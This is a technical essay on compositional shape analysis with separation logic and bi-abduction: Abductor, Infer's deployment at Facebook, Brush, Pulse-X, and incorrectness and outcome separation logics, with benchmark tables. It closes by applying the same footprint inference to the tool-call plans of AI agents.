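Each iteration moves two cells along, so the program faults on any list with an odd number of cells. The analyser generates two candidate preconditions, x = 0 ∧ emp and a non-empty list of any length, and the second wrongly includes odd lists. A formula that distinguished odd lists from even ones would fix this case, but every abstraction fails on some program.

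### The second pass

To remove wrong guesses, the analyser runs a second, forward pass from each candidate precondition, this time without abducing anything. If an operation needs memory that the current state doesn't provide, the analyser discards the candidate. If the pass succeeds, it yields the postconditions.

For free_list, the second pass starts from ls(x, 0). Inside the loop x is not 0, so the list must have a first cell, and the analyser unrolls the segment into x ↦ Z * ls(Z, 0). The loop body frees that cell and sets x to Z. This leaves ls(x, 0) again, so a single run of the body covers every iteration. After the loop x is 0 and the heap is empty, so the analyser infers from the code {list(x)} free_list(x) {emp}, the same specification given earlier for disposelist.

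For needs_even_list, the non-empty candidate is x ↦ X * ls(X, 0). The first read moves x to X. The segment ls(X, 0) may be empty, so the analyser can't prove that a cell exists for the second read, and it discards the candidate. Only x = 0 ∧ emp remains, which is correct but almost useless.

The soundness theorem of Calcagno and colleagues states that if the analysis of a procedure C terminates and returns a precondition P with the possible final states Q₁ to Qₖ, then

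{P} C {Q₁ ∨ … ∨ Qₖ}

is a valid triple, which also rules out memory faults. The postcondition over-approximates what C does, which means that it covers every possible outcome and perhaps some impossible ones. The theorem assumes that the program runs sequentially and that the specifications of the built-in operations are correct. Its proof depends only on the second pass, which uses only sound proof rules. A bad guess in the first pass can therefore cost the analyser a specification but can't make it return a false one.

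The theorem does not guarantee a useful specification. If the second pass discards every candidate, the summary is empty, so the theorem holds trivially. The analyser then in effect treats the procedure as one that might fault from any state. The theorem also does not guarantee that the precondition admits most safe calls, or that the procedure terminates.

Before they turned to abduction, Calcagno and colleagues built an analysis that worked backwards from the end of the procedure, computing what each operation needs. They abandoned it because it generated an enormous number of abstract states and took several seconds on a trivial list traversal. They also cite a 2009 bottom-up analysis by Gulavani and others that does not use abstraction and so needs no second pass. They leave open how far such an analysis can go.

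### Thirteen small programs

Calcagno and colleagues tested the guesses by running their prototype, Abductor, on 13 typical list programs. They chose programs that existing analyses could already handle when a person supplied the precondition, so any failure would probably come from precondition inference rather than from the formulas. Abductor found at least one safe precondition for 12 of the programs. It generated 150 candidates in all, and the second pass discarded 30. The table below shows some of the results, with many redundant candidates removed from the last column.

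| Program | Candidates | Discarded | Inferred precondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append list y to list x | 4 | 0 | ls(x, 0) |
| Append, then free the result | 17 | 0 | ls(x, 0) * ls(y, 0) |
| Reverse list c | 4 | 0 | ls(c, 0) |
| Merge two sorted lists | 30 | 30 | None |

The precondition for append doesn't mention a list at y because the program never reads any cell of the second list. It only walks to the end of the first list and makes the last cell point to y. If the program then frees the combined list, it accesses the second list's cells, so the inferred precondition includes them too. A person specifying append might well have required two lists out of habit. The inferred precondition is more general and stays close to what the code accesses.

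All 30 discarded candidates came from merge. A merge program repeatedly takes the smaller of the two front elements, and when one list runs out it attaches the rest of the other. It therefore follows one list to the end and stops partway through the other, at a point that depends on the values in the lists. Abductor doesn't track these values. It correctly found that the program follows only one list to the end, then generalised to one list that ends in 0 and another that may end at any address. The second list may be too short, in which case the program runs past its end, so the second pass rejected every candidate.

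The precondition ls(x, 0) * ls(y, 0) would have been safe for merge, and Abductor's formulas can express it. But no single run follows both lists to the end, so no path through the code requires both lists to be complete.

Calcagno and colleagues acknowledge that these programs are very simple, but note that only a few years earlier researchers were publishing papers on analyzing such programs with preconditions written by hand.

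### A device driver

A harder test was a Windows driver for Firewire, a standard for connecting devices to a computer. The driver has about 10,000 lines of code and 121 procedures. SpaceInvader had previously proved that a corrected version contained no pointer faults, but its builders first had to write code that set up the data structures and called the driver's main routines. Abductor analysed the driver without this extra code.

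Abductor found a consistent specification, meaning one whose precondition is not contradictory, for all 121 procedures. Consistency is a weak requirement, since a precondition that admits only one unusual state would meet it. But the procedures call one another, and Abductor could not have found specifications for the higher-level procedures if the specifications of the lower-level ones had been too vague to use. Some inferred preconditions are also quite elaborate. One top-level procedure requires several circular lists, some with elements that point to further lists.

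In one respect, the inferred preconditions were more informative than the ones people had written. The Firewire driver works with lower-level drivers, and a person would normally require all of these to be allocated. Abductor found that whether the code accesses them depends on the values of certain parameters.

For a routine called t1394Diag_PnpRemoveDevice, however, Abductor inferred a precondition so specific that it excludes many of the paths through the code. The specification is true, but it would not have applied to the calls in SpaceInvader's setup code. Calcagno and colleagues therefore do not claim to have verified the driver as thoroughly as SpaceInvader did. They suggest that more expressive formulas might have produced a more general precondition. An analysis that starts from the callers has an advantage here because it works from the states they pass to the routine.

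### Inputs on which a program never stops

Inferred preconditions also tend to exclude inputs on which the program runs forever, because the analyser reports preconditions only for paths that reach the end of the procedure. For example, if a procedure enters an empty endless loop when x is 0 and otherwise returns, the analyser infers only x ≠ 0 ∧ emp, even though the loop touches no memory and so cannot cause a memory fault.

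The same thing happened with one of the small programs, which deletes an element with a given value from a list. If the list is circular and doesn't contain the value, the program searches forever without faulting. Abductor did not include this case in its preconditions.

An inferred precondition doesn't always guarantee termination. Suppose a procedure tries to allocate a cell and loops forever if the allocation succeeds. The analyser infers emp, because the procedure reaches its end when allocation fails. Nothing in the starting state, as the analyser models it, determines whether the allocation will succeed, so no precondition could separate the two outcomes. Calcagno and colleagues don't regard the preference for terminating runs as essential, and say they could have recorded the other safe preconditions too.

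### Branches that need different preconditions

The two-pass method has a more serious weakness when a program's path depends on something other than its arguments, such as user input. For example, a procedure might write to the cell at x or the cell at y, depending on a value that is unknown when the procedure starts. The first pass follows each branch separately and proposes x ↦ – for one and y ↦ – for the other. Neither is safe, since the program may take the other branch, so the second pass discards both. The procedure ends up with no specification, even though x ↦ – * y ↦ – would be safe for both branches. Calcagno and colleagues observe that rerunning the first pass from its own candidates would find this precondition.

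Abductor offered an optional heuristic for combining the preconditions of different branches, and Infer later used it by default. Sextl, Rogalewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Shape Analysis with Shared Abduction and Biabductive Loop Acceleration*, show that this heuristic is fragile. One of their examples copies data from one of three list nodes, chosen partly by user input. Infer found a safe precondition for when two of the node pointers differ, but none for when they are equal. When they renamed one parameter from "hd" to "first", Infer found the missing precondition and Abductor crashed.

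Their alternative, shared abduction, keeps a single precondition for all paths that the program might take from the same starting state. They use this example, where the outer condition depends on something unknown:

```
nested(x, y, z):
    if unknown():
        if y ≠ 0:
            return [y]
        else:
            return [z]
    else:
        return [x]
```

The original method generates a separate precondition for each of the three return statements, and all three are unsafe. With shared abduction, the analyser keeps a single precondition for both branches of the outer conditional and a separate current state for each. Suppose it first analyses the branch that reads x. It finds that x ↦ – is missing and adds this cell to the shared precondition and to the other branch's current state. The frame rule also justifies adding the cell to the other branch.

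The inner condition, y ≠ 0, depends on an argument, so the caller can know which way it will go. Here the analyser splits its work into two cases with separate preconditions, and both keep the cell at x. It ends up with

y ≠ 0 ∧ (x ↦ – * y ↦ –)

y = 0 ∧ (x ↦ – * z ↦ –)

The procedure has the memory it needs whether the unknown condition is true or false. As before, the separating conjunctions exclude some safe calls in which pointers are equal. Sextl and colleagues prove that adding shared abduction to an analysis that is sound for code without branches makes it sound for all code without loops, with no second pass.

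Sextl and colleagues compare shared abduction with tri-abduction, which Zilberstein and others proposed for finding a single precondition for two branches at once. Shared abduction handles the branches one after the other, so it may find a less general precondition, but tool builders can add it to an existing bi-abduction procedure. Sextl and colleagues expect tri-abduction's extra precision to matter rarely, and no one had built an analyser on it when they wrote.

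### Checking a loop in one pass

Sextl and colleagues also replace the guess about loops with one that the analyser checks immediately. They rely on the observation that most loops over lists do the same thing to each element in turn. After one iteration of free_list, the analyser knows that the loop needed one cell at X, that x has moved to the address stored in that cell, and that the cell is now gone. From this it constructs a candidate loop invariant, a description meant to be true before and after every iteration:

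| | Cells already visited | Cells still to visit |
|---|---|---|
| Required at the start | ls(X, x) | ls(x, 0) |
| Present now | emp | ls(x, 0) |

The analyser then executes the loop body once more from this general state, without abducing more memory. If the body runs safely and ends in a state that the invariant covers, the guess is correct. Setting x to 0 then gives the specification of the whole loop, with precondition ls(X, 0) and postcondition emp. If the check fails, the analyser gives up on the loop immediately instead of carrying a bad precondition through the rest of the procedure. Sextl and colleagues prove that this method either fails or returns a valid triple.

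The older method abstracts the precondition and the current state separately, and typically needs two or three iterations before the formulas stop changing. It then analyses the loop again in the second pass. Nested loops multiply the number of analyses. For a program that computes a weighted sum over a list of lists, Sextl and colleagues count nine analyses of the inner loop in the first pass alone. Their own method analyses each of the two loops twice.

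The older method never finishes on this program because the running total depends on the value in every node visited so far. Abstraction can't fold those nodes into a list segment while the formula for the total refers to their contents. The new method separates the list from the rest of the state and marks the total as unknown, which is enough to prove memory safety.

The older method also fails on a loop that starts at the third cell of a list. The code before the loop needs two cells, but abstraction merges them with the rest of the list and produces the precondition "a non-empty list", which also allows a list with one cell. The program would fault on such a list, so the second pass discards the precondition.

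Sextl and colleagues implemented both techniques in Brush, a prototype based on the earlier research analyser Broom. They tested it on 73 small C programs against Broom, Abductor and an old version of Infer that still used this kind of analysis. They counted a program as handled if the tool found a sound specification for every function and reported the expected errors without false alarms.

| Source of the programs | Number | Brush | Broom | Infer 1.1.0 | Abductor |
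|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples from the Broom paper | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Broom's regression tests | 47 | 47 | 47 | 34 | 12 |
| New hand-written programs | 16 | 16 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 73 | 73 | 64 | 37 | 18 |

The total they print for Infer is 47, but their figures for the separate groups add up to 37. Either way, the selection favours Brush. Most of the programs come from the test suite of the tool it extends, and these tests usually have no more than ten lines. Several of the new programs were written to test shared abduction and the treatment of loops. Sextl and colleagues left out the memory-safety benchmarks of SV-COMP, a software verification competition, because those consist mainly of complete programs with data structures that Brush can't describe. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how often Brush would succeed on ordinary code. The comparison with Broom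 is more informative because the two tools share most of their code. Brush handled nine programs that Broom could not.

The effect on speed is clearest for loops. On 11 programs with 19 loops between them, Brush analysed 39 loop iterations and Broom 121. Brush took 1.85 seconds on average for programs with loops, and Broom took 38.2. For programs with branches but no loops, the difference was small, 22.3 seconds against 24.8.

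Brush handles only lists, and only when the program walks through them in order. It doesn't support recursive procedures. It is also much slower than comparable tools, partly because it calls a general-purpose solver to reason precisely about arithmetic on addresses. Neither Brush nor Broom can yet analyse a large code base.

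## Infer at Facebook and the move from proofs to bug reports

Calcagno and colleagues ran Abductor, the prototype from 2011, on 13 open-source projects without writing a precondition for any of them, and with a limit of one second per procedure. The largest was version 2.6.30 of the Linux kernel, with about three million lines of C. This table shows five of the 13.

| Program | Lines of code | Procedures | Procedures with a specification | Seconds on one core |
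|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux 2.6.30 (operating-system kernel) | 3,032,000 | 143,768 | 60.0% | 9,617 |
| Gimp 2.4.6 (image editor) | 705,000 | 16,087 | 53.6% | 8,422 |
| Cyrus imapd 2.3.13 (mail server) | 225,000 | 1,654 | 68.2% | 1,132 |
| OpenSSL 0.9.8g (cryptographic library) | 224,000 | 4,982 | 67.3% | 1,450 |
| Bind 9.5.0 (internet name server) | 167,000 | 4,384 | 39.7% | 1,196 |

Bind and Cyrus mark the two ends of the range for the 12 programs other than Linux. (For Cyrus, the counts in the paper give 69.5%, slightly more than the percentage printed beside them.)

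The Linux run took 2 hours and 40 minutes, or about 15 procedures a second. Calcagno and colleagues see no deep reason for this speed, except perhaps that the analysis looks for small specifications. The analysis can also work on one file at a time, so it never had to fit the whole kernel into the machine's 4 GB of memory. Using eight cores made the run four times faster. Very few procedures reached the time limit. When Abductor failed, the usual reason was that it found no consistent precondition.

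The paper counts a procedure as "proven" if Abductor found at least one specification whose precondition is not contradictory, the same weak requirement as for the Firewire driver. The count doesn't show whether the procedure's actual callers satisfy that precondition, so proving 60% of procedures does not mean 60% of Linux is free of memory faults. The proofs also rely on a simplified model of C, which ignores concurrency, treats arrays imprecisely and assumes that library procedures with no available code have no side effects. Calcagno and colleagues say they used these programs to test scale, not precision.

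Most of the specifications were simple and involved no lists. In Cyrus, only 18 procedures had preconditions with complex structures such as nested lists. One of them, freeentryatts, frees a list whose elements each hold another list, and calls freeattvalues to free each inner list. Abductor's specification of freeattvalues describes only the inner list, and the frame rule accounts for the outer one. The Linux result depends on small specifications like this one, since describing the kernel's whole memory at every step would take far too much computation.

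### From Monoidics to code review

Some of the researchers behind bi-abduction founded a start-up, Monoidics, in 2009. Facebook acquired it in 2013, and the team adapted its analyser to Facebook's mobile apps. When Facebook released the tool as open source in 2015 under the name Infer, it was already checking the company's main Android and iOS apps, which more than a billion people used. It reported null dereferences (attempts to access memory through a null pointer) and leaks of memory and other resources. Such errors are more troublesome in a phone app than on a website because a fix takes effect only after people update the app.

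Facebook's programmers often submitted more than a thousand changes to the mobile code in a day. Another programmer reviews each change before it enters the shared code base. Infer analyses the change during this review and posts its findings as comments next to those of the human reviewers.

Infer has to be quick to take part in code review. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich et al., 2019) gives a target of 15 to 20 minutes per change, whereas analysing an entire app could take more than an hour.

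Per-procedure summaries make the shorter time possible. An analysis that starts from the program's main procedure would have to go through all the code leading to an edited procedure. Infer can start at the edited procedure and reuse the stored summaries of the procedures it calls, so the time a run takes depends mainly on the size of the change. Infer's documentation page *Separation logic and bi-abduction* describes this reuse as very powerful when programmers build the tool into their development environment.

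By default, Infer comments only on issues that a code change introduces. It analyses the code before and after the change and compares the two lists of issues. To match them, it computes a fingerprint for each issue from the type of bug and the parts of the error message that don't depend on the bug's location. Moving a file or adding a line above an old bug therefore doesn't make the bug look new.

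Summaries also let a quick analysis find errors that span many procedures. In OpenSSL, one procedure used the result of X509_gmtime_adj without checking whether it was null. The null value arose several calls further down, and Infer's explanation of the error had 61 steps. Infer could find the error because the specification it inferred for X509_gmtime_adj included null as a possible result. Distefano and colleagues looked at fixes from 2017 for null dereferences, security issues and data races (two threads accessing the same memory at once, with at least one writing to it). More than half of the fixes were for bugs that crossed procedure boundaries.

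### What programmers did with the reports

Facebook usually measured success by the fix rate, the proportion of reported issues that programmers resolved. In 2015, it reported a fix rate of around 80% for Infer over the preceding months.

Distefano and colleagues described an earlier deployment that had failed. Infer ran once a night on the whole Android code base, and the team went through the resulting issues by hand and assigned 20 to 30 of them to the programmers who seemed best placed to resolve them. The team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false, but the fix rate was close to zero. They then used the same analysis to report issues during code review, and the fix rate rose to over 70%.

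Facebook's programmers offered two explanations. A report that arrives overnight interrupts their current work and makes them recall code they may have written long ago, whereas during a review they already have the code in mind. The overnight report may also reach the wrong person, since the author may have left the company, while a comment on a new change nearly always reaches someone responsible for it.

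The comparison was not controlled, since the nightly run listed bugs in code already in use, while the review comments concerned new bugs, which programmers may consider more urgent. The first group was also small. Even so, a difference this large means that a fix rate doesn't measure an analyser's accuracy, because it depends heavily on when and to whom the tool reports. Fix rates are most useful for comparing tools under the same conditions.

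### Why a failed proof is a poor bug report

Infer's original analysis tried to prove that procedures were safe, but programmers wanted bug reports. The tool derived these from the places where a proof failed.

A proof can fail even though the program is correct, as Abductor's did for the program that merges two sorted lists. An over-approximate description may include states that never occur, and the proof fails if one of them leads to a fault. Abductor's results on Cyrus indicate how often this might happen. Among the procedures for which it found no specification, it reported 84 potential memory leaks. After a quick inspection, Calcagno and colleagues judged 19 real and 26 false, and could not easily decide about the other 39.

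Le, Raad and colleagues (2022) explain in *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* that Infer used heuristics to decide which failed proofs to report. Its developers refined these heuristics based on how programmers responded to the reports. The high fix rates suggest that the heuristics worked reasonably well at Facebook, but no theory explained why they should work or showed whether they would work elsewhere.

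### Triples that establish bugs

In 2019, O'Hearn proposed incorrectness logic, which proves that bugs exist. Raad and others combined it with separation logic in 2020, and the result is called incorrectness separation logic. Its triples use square brackets:

[P] C [ok: Q]

[P] C [er: Q]

The first triple means that every state satisfying Q can be reached by running C to completion from some state satisfying P. The second means the same for runs that end in an error. These triples are under-approximate, meaning that Q contains only outcomes that can occur but may not contain all of them.

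In an ordinary triple {P} C {Q}, Q must cover every run from P, so an analyser that is unsure may add states to Q but never remove any. With [P] C [ok: Q], it may remove states from Q but not add any, so an analyser that runs out of time can ignore some paths through a procedure, and everything it has established about the others remains true.

Le and colleagues use a procedure that follows two pointers and then writes a value:

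```
set(y, v):
    z := [y]
    [z] := v
```

The over-approximate summary needs one triple:

{y ↦ W * W ↦ –} set(y, v) {y ↦ W * W ↦ v}

It gives the memory that `set` needs to run safely, but not what happens without that memory. The under-approximate summary also records how `set` can go wrong. In the table below, y ↛ means that the program has freed the cell at y.

| Starting state | Result | Final state |
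|---|---|---|
| y ↦ W * W ↦ – | ok | y ↦ W * W ↦ v |
| y = nil | er | y = nil |
| y ↛ | er | y ↛ |
| y ↦ nil | er | y ↦ nil |
| y ↦ W * W ↛ | er | y ↦ W * W ↛ |

Now take a procedure that calls set incorrectly, and assume that the allocation succeeds:

```
caller():
    x := malloc()
    [x] := nil
    set(x, 1)
```

Before the call, the state is x ↦ nil. An analyser with the over-approximate summary needs a cell at the address stored in x. That address is nil, where no cell can exist, so every candidate precondition is contradictory and caller gets no specification. The merge program got none either, so an empty summary does not distinguish a broken procedure from a correct one that the analyser could not handle. With the under-approximate summary, exactly one row fits, the fourth. The analyser obtains

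[emp] caller() [er: ∃L. L ↦ nil]

which is a proof that caller can fail.

The frame rule requires a change to the logic, which is why the table has a symbol for freed cells. In ordinary separation logic, free has the specification {x ↦ –} free(x) {emp}. If we read this as an under-approximate triple and add the frame x ↦ 1, we get

[x ↦ – * x ↦ 1] free(x) [ok: x ↦ 1]

No state satisfies this precondition. An ordinary triple with a contradictory precondition is trivially true. This one is false, because it implies that states with x ↦ 1 are reachable, and nothing is reachable from an empty set of starting states. Raad and others therefore keep a record of the freed cell:

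[x ↦ –] free(x) [ok: x ↛]

Adding x ↦ 1 now makes both sides contradictory. The triple no longer implies that any state is reachable, so it is true again.

Bi-abduction also changes direction. In the original question, the current state A and the anti-frame had to entail the callee's precondition G and the frame, because an ordinary triple remains true when its precondition gets stronger. An under-approximate triple remains true when its precondition gets weaker, since more starting states can only make more final states reachable. The entailment therefore has to run the other way:

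G * ?frame ⊢ A * ?anti-frame

The analyser then uses the anti-frame and the frame as before.

### Pulse and its limits on search

Infer's current engine for memory errors, Pulse, reports bugs on this basis. Le and colleagues built a research version, Pulse-X, and describe it in detail.

Like Abductor, Pulse-X executes a procedure symbolically from an empty heap, but it follows each loop for a fixed number of iterations instead of looking for loop invariants. It keeps a fixed number of symbolic states at each point in the code and discards the rest. Since a buggy run is finite, Pulse-X doesn't need a formula that covers lists of every length, and it has no list predicates. It also has no abstraction step that might guess wrongly, so it doesn't need a second pass to check the guesses. Le and colleagues call the method simple-minded and say they were pleasantly surprised by how well it worked.

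The limits cause Pulse-X to miss bugs. In one version of OpenSSL, the procedure chopup_args could dereference null if an allocation failed, and the main procedure called it in a way that made this possible. But the call came after 20 conditional statements and two loops, and Pulse-X hit its limit on symbolic states before reaching the call.

Dropping a path is more serious when the goal is to find a procedure's footprint. An over-approximate specification covers every run from its precondition, so the precondition must include all the existing memory those runs access. An under-approximate specification covers only the paths the analyser followed, and a run along another path may touch cells missing from the specification.

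### Which errors to report

An error triple can be true and still not be worth a programmer's time. The second row of the table for set proves that the procedure crashes when y is nil. Nearly every procedure that takes a pointer has a triple like this, and the procedure's author usually assumes that callers won't pass nil.

Le and colleagues therefore distinguish latent errors, which occur only if the caller supplies certain inputs, from manifest errors, which can occur whatever the caller does. Formally, an error triple for C is manifest if, from every starting state, C has some run that ends in the error. Pulse-X reports manifest null dereferences and stores latent ones in the summary. If a caller supplies the inputs that trigger a latent error, the error may become manifest in the caller. In the example above, set has only latent errors, but the resulting error in caller is manifest.

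Checking every possible starting state directly would be impractical, so Pulse-X looks at the form of the triple. The precondition must be emp with no other requirements, which lets the frame rule extend it to any heap. The postcondition must be satisfiable, and it must not depend on the caller's values or on which address an allocation returns. The last condition excludes errors like the one in this procedure:

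```
f(x):
    z := malloc()
    if z = x:
        error()
```

The error can occur if x holds an address that is free at the start, since malloc may then return that address. If a cell already exists at x, malloc can't return x, so the error can't occur. The error is therefore latent, even though the triple that describes it can have an empty precondition.

Le and colleagues prove that if a procedure in a complete program has a manifest error, then either the program never reaches that procedure or some run from the main procedure leads to an error. The proof applies to their model of programs, so the implementation can still raise false alarms in situations the model doesn't cover, mostly when a procedure calls code unavailable for analysis.

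In practice, Pulse-X also reports some errors that are not manifest. It reports all memory leaks, including latent ones, because a leak is rarely the caller's fault and is usually easy to fix. It reports latent null dereferences in the main procedure, which has no callers. It also reports some errors whose preconditions require memory, as in a procedure that frees x and then writes to it. That error is not strictly manifest, because if x is already free at the start, the procedure fails when it frees x, before it reaches the write.

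Infer's production engine, Pulse, follows a similar policy. According to Infer's documentation page *Pulse*, it reports an error only when every condition on the path to the error holds regardless of input. If a procedure dereferences null only when its argument n is positive, Pulse does not report the procedure itself, but it does report a call that passes 1. Le and colleagues say that a slightly relaxed version of their criterion removed enough false alarms for Meta, formerly Facebook, to turn on Pulse's null-pointer checks in production. Programmers then fixed tens of new bugs during code review, with a fix rate above 80%.

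### The OpenSSL study

Le and colleagues compared Pulse-X with the then-current version of Infer on OpenSSL 1.0.1h, an old release that Infer's developers had analysed in 2015. They checked later versions of the code to see which of the reported problems the maintainers had fixed.

| OpenSSL 1.0.1h | Pulse-X | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| Issues reported | 26 | 80 |
| Fixed since | 19 | 39 |
| Fix rate | 73% | 49% |

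Eight of the fixed bugs appear in both columns. Pulse-X analyzed 8,658 procedures in four minutes of processor time. Of the seven reports that don't count as fixed, three concern bugs still in the code and four concern procedures the maintainers have removed.

Pulse-X found 306 issues and withheld 280 of them as latent. The withheld issues included all 41 of the unfixed issues that Infer reported, which is good evidence that withholding latent issues removes reports nobody would act on. But it also removes some useful ones. Infer reported about twice as many bugs that maintainers later fixed as Pulse-X did. Pulse-X also reported only four of 15 bugs that Infer had found in 2015 and the maintainers had fixed, and it withheld another five as latent. The version of Infer used in the study also reported only four of the 15, and Le and colleagues don't know why it missed the others. They conclude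 that there may be room to loosen the criterion for reporting an issue, and they do not claim that Pulse-X is the better tool.

The second test used OpenSSL 3.0.0, a recent version with 22,979 procedures. Pulse-X reported 30 issues in 16 minutes of processor time. Le and colleagues judged 15 of them to be real, five to be possible and ten to be probably false. They sent the 15 with proposed fixes to the maintainers, who agreed that all 15 were real. This agreement is stronger evidence than the fix rate on the old version, where some fixes may have been side effects of unrelated changes. Infer reported 116 issues on the same code, including seven of the 15. Le and colleagues noticed that over 40 of the 116 were probably false, but did not examine the rest closely enough to compare the two tools.

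Two of the 15 bugs took some discussion. In one, a procedure used the result of app_malloc without checking for null. A maintainer replied that the report was wrong, because app_malloc stops the program if allocation fails. The code contained two procedures with that name, and the trace from Pulse-X led to the other one, which could return null. The other bug was a memory leak in a 426-line procedure, nearly three years old. It occurred only if an earlier allocation had failed, which might easily never happen in a test. A maintainer worried that the proposed fix would free the same memory twice and suggested a different one. Le and colleagues ran Pulse-X on that version and found the leak was still there.

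Le and colleagues also ran both tools on ten large programs, including the two versions of OpenSSL. Running times ranged from 4 to 900 minutes, and the tools were similar in speed and number of reports. The accuracy results come from OpenSSL alone, and they caution that these results may not hold for other code.

### One logic for proofs and bugs

Zilberstein and others proposed outcome separation logic as a shared foundation for proofs and bug reports. Without one, a company that wants both would seem to need two analysers, since an ordinary triple can't establish a bug and an under-approximate one can't establish safety.

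Its postconditions describe the whole collection of outcomes that a program may have. The formula Q₁ ⊕ Q₂ is true of a collection that divides into two parts, one whose states all satisfy Q₁ and one whose states all satisfy Q₂, with at least one outcome in each. Take a procedure that allocates a cell and writes to it without checking for failure:

```
new_cell():
    x := malloc()
    [x] := 7
```

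Its outcome triple is

⟨emp⟩ new_cell() ⟨(ok: x ↦ 7) ⊕ (er: x = nil)⟩

This means every run ends in one of these two ways, and both do occur. The second part proves there is a bug. If the procedure checked for nil before writing, the second part would be ok: x = nil. The triple would then have no error outcome and would prove the procedure safe.

An analyser that is only looking for bugs can replace the part it doesn't care about with ⊤, which is true of any collection of outcomes:

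⟨emp⟩ new_cell() ⟨(er: x = nil) ⊕ ⊤⟩

As with Pulse, this lets the analyser skip some paths. The triple also guarantees that every state satisfying the precondition has a run that leads to the error, the same guarantee Le and colleagues require of a manifest error. In incorrectness separation logic, [P] C [er: Q] guarantees that each final state in Q is reachable from some state in P, but some states in P may not lead to the error.

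Because a single triple describes all the outcomes from one starting state, the analyser needs a single precondition for all the branches. Consider again the procedure that writes to the cell at x or the cell at y depending on an unknown value, so that one branch needs x ↦ – and the other y ↦ –. Tri-abduction takes the preconditions P₁ and P₂ of the two branches and looks for three unknowns, one anti-frame and two frames, such that

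?anti-frame ⊢ P₁ * ?frame₁

?anti-frame ⊢ P₂ * ?frame₂

In this example, the anti-frame is x ↦ – * y ↦ –. The first branch leaves y ↦ – as its frame and the second leaves x ↦ –. There is another solution for when the pointers are equal, with the anti-frame x = y ∧ x ↦ – and nothing left over on either branch. If the procedure writes 7, the first solution gives

⟨x ↦ – * y ↦ –⟩ C ⟨(ok: x ↦ 7 * y ↦ –) ⊕ (ok: x ↦ – * y ↦ 7)⟩

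The precondition includes the memory that either branch may need, although any one run writes to only one of the cells. For bug-finding, the analyser can replace one of the branches with ⊤, and it then doesn't need tri-abduction. As of 2025, no analyser had been built on tri-abduction, so this flexibility was still largely theoretical.

### Infer in 2026

Until version 0.13.0, bi-abduction was the only analysis that Infer ran by default. From that version, Infer also ran several others by default, including RacerD, which looks for data races in Java. After version 1.1.0, Pulse replaced the original checker, Biabduction, as the default engine for memory errors, according to the Infer changelog. Infer's documentation page for Biabduction then marked the checker as deprecated and due for removal.

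Infer 1.3.0 removed Biabduction. The release notes recommend that its users switch to Pulse, which makes Pulse the recommended engine in 2026. The release also adds a feature to Pulse, off by default, that merges symbolic states into an over-approximation so that the analysis can combine over-approximation with under-approximation.

The removal affects one checker and leaves Infer's basic design in place. In January 2026, speakers at the program verification conference VMCAI still described Infer as a compositional tool based on separation logic and abstract interpretation, the general theory of over-approximate program analysis. But users who want the original checker, whose preconditions cover every run, now have to install an older release, as Sextl and others did to compare it with Brush.

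## Inferring an agent's footprint from its plan

An agent's plan is a short program whose built-in operations are tool calls. An analyser can analyse the plan the way Abductor analyses a procedure, with files, database tables and accounts in place of memory cells, and tool contracts in place of the specifications for operations such as free.

### A plan that writes a report

As an illustration, take an invented plan that produces a sales report:

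```
make_report():
    c := read(config)
    create(t)
    query(sales, t)
    copy(t, report)
    delete(t)
```

The plan is to read a configuration file, create a temporary file t, run a fixed query on the sales table and write the result to t, copy t to an existing file called report, and delete t. The formula r ↦ v now means that a resource named r exists and has content v.

Unlike memory allocation, where the system picks the new cell's address, creating a file uses a name t that the plan picks, and it fails if t already exists. So create can't have the precondition emp, because the frame rule would then make it safe in every state, including states that contain t. Its contract needs another spatial formula, unused(r), which is true of a piece of state that consists only of the free name r. No state satisfies unused(t) * t ↦ –.

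The contracts are as follows, where q(V) is the result of the query on a table with content V.

| Tool call | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| c := read(r) | r ↦ V | c = V ∧ r ↦ V |
| create(r) | unused(r) | r ↦ empty |
| query(s, r) | s ↦ V * r ↦ – | s ↦ V * r ↦ q(V) |
| copy(r, s) | r ↦ V * s ↦ – | r ↦ V * s ↦ V |
| delete(r) | r ↦ – | unused(r) |

The analyser starts from emp and goes through the plan once.

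| Step | Anti-frame | Frame | State after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| c := read(config) | config ↦ c | emp | config ↦ c |
| create(t) | unused(t) | config ↦ c | config ↦ c * t ↦ empty |
| query(sales, t) | sales ↦ v | config ↦ c | config ↦ c * sales ↦ v * t ↦ q(v) |
| copy(t, report) | report ↦ – | config ↦ c * sales ↦ v | config ↦ c * sales ↦ v * t ↦ q(v) * report ↦ q(v) |
| delete(t) | emp | config ↦ c * sales ↦ v * report ↦ q(v) | config ↦ c * sales ↦ v * report ↦ q(v) * unused(t) |

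The anti-frames together give the precondition of the whole plan:

config ↦ c * sales ↦ v * report ↦ – * unused(t)

The last three steps need `t` to exist, but `create` makes it, so the precondition requires only that the name `t` be free. The old content of `report` doesn't matter because `copy` overwrites it. By the frame rule, every other file, table and account stays as it was.

### When a file determines the path

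Suppose the configuration file contains the path for the output, so that the fourth step is copy(t, c) instead of copy(t, report). Nothing in the state before that step has the name c, so the analyser adds c ↦ – to the anti-frame, and the precondition becomes

config ↦ c * sales ↦ v * c ↦ – * unused(t)

The footprint now depends on the contents of config. The plan overwrites report if config contains "report", and archive if it contains "archive". The formula describes both cases, but nobody can list the files in the footprint from the plan alone.

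The separating conjunctions also require c to differ from sales. The analyser did not establish this, because its fast search ignores most aliases and never examined the case where config contains "sales".

In that case the first three steps run as before. The copy step then replaces the sales table with the query's result, and the original data is gone. Every tool call succeeds, because t and sales are different resources and copy asks for nothing more. A correct triple for this case is

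{config ↦ sales * sales ↦ v * unused(t)} make_report() {config ↦ sales * sales ↦ q(v) * unused(t)}

An exact abduction algorithm would also find this case. The triple from the fast search is still true, but its precondition is false here, so it guarantees nothing about the run.

When Infer's original analysis inferred a precondition for a procedure, it could check whether the procedure's callers met it. A plan has no calling code and starts from whatever the file system and database contain at the time, so the program that executes the plan has to test the precondition at run time. Before the first step, the program can test parts of the precondition, such as whether sales exists and t is unused. It can compare c with the other names only after reading config. In this plan nothing has changed by then, so stopping is harmless. If the plan created t first, stopping would leave a stray file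 behind. A planner can make it easier to stop safely by putting the reads that determine names before any writes.

The test is reliable only if no other program changes the same resources before the plan finishes. Calcagno and colleagues' soundness theorem similarly assumes that the program runs sequentially, which is harder to defend for a shared folder than for the memory of a single process.

### Footprints in earlier planning research

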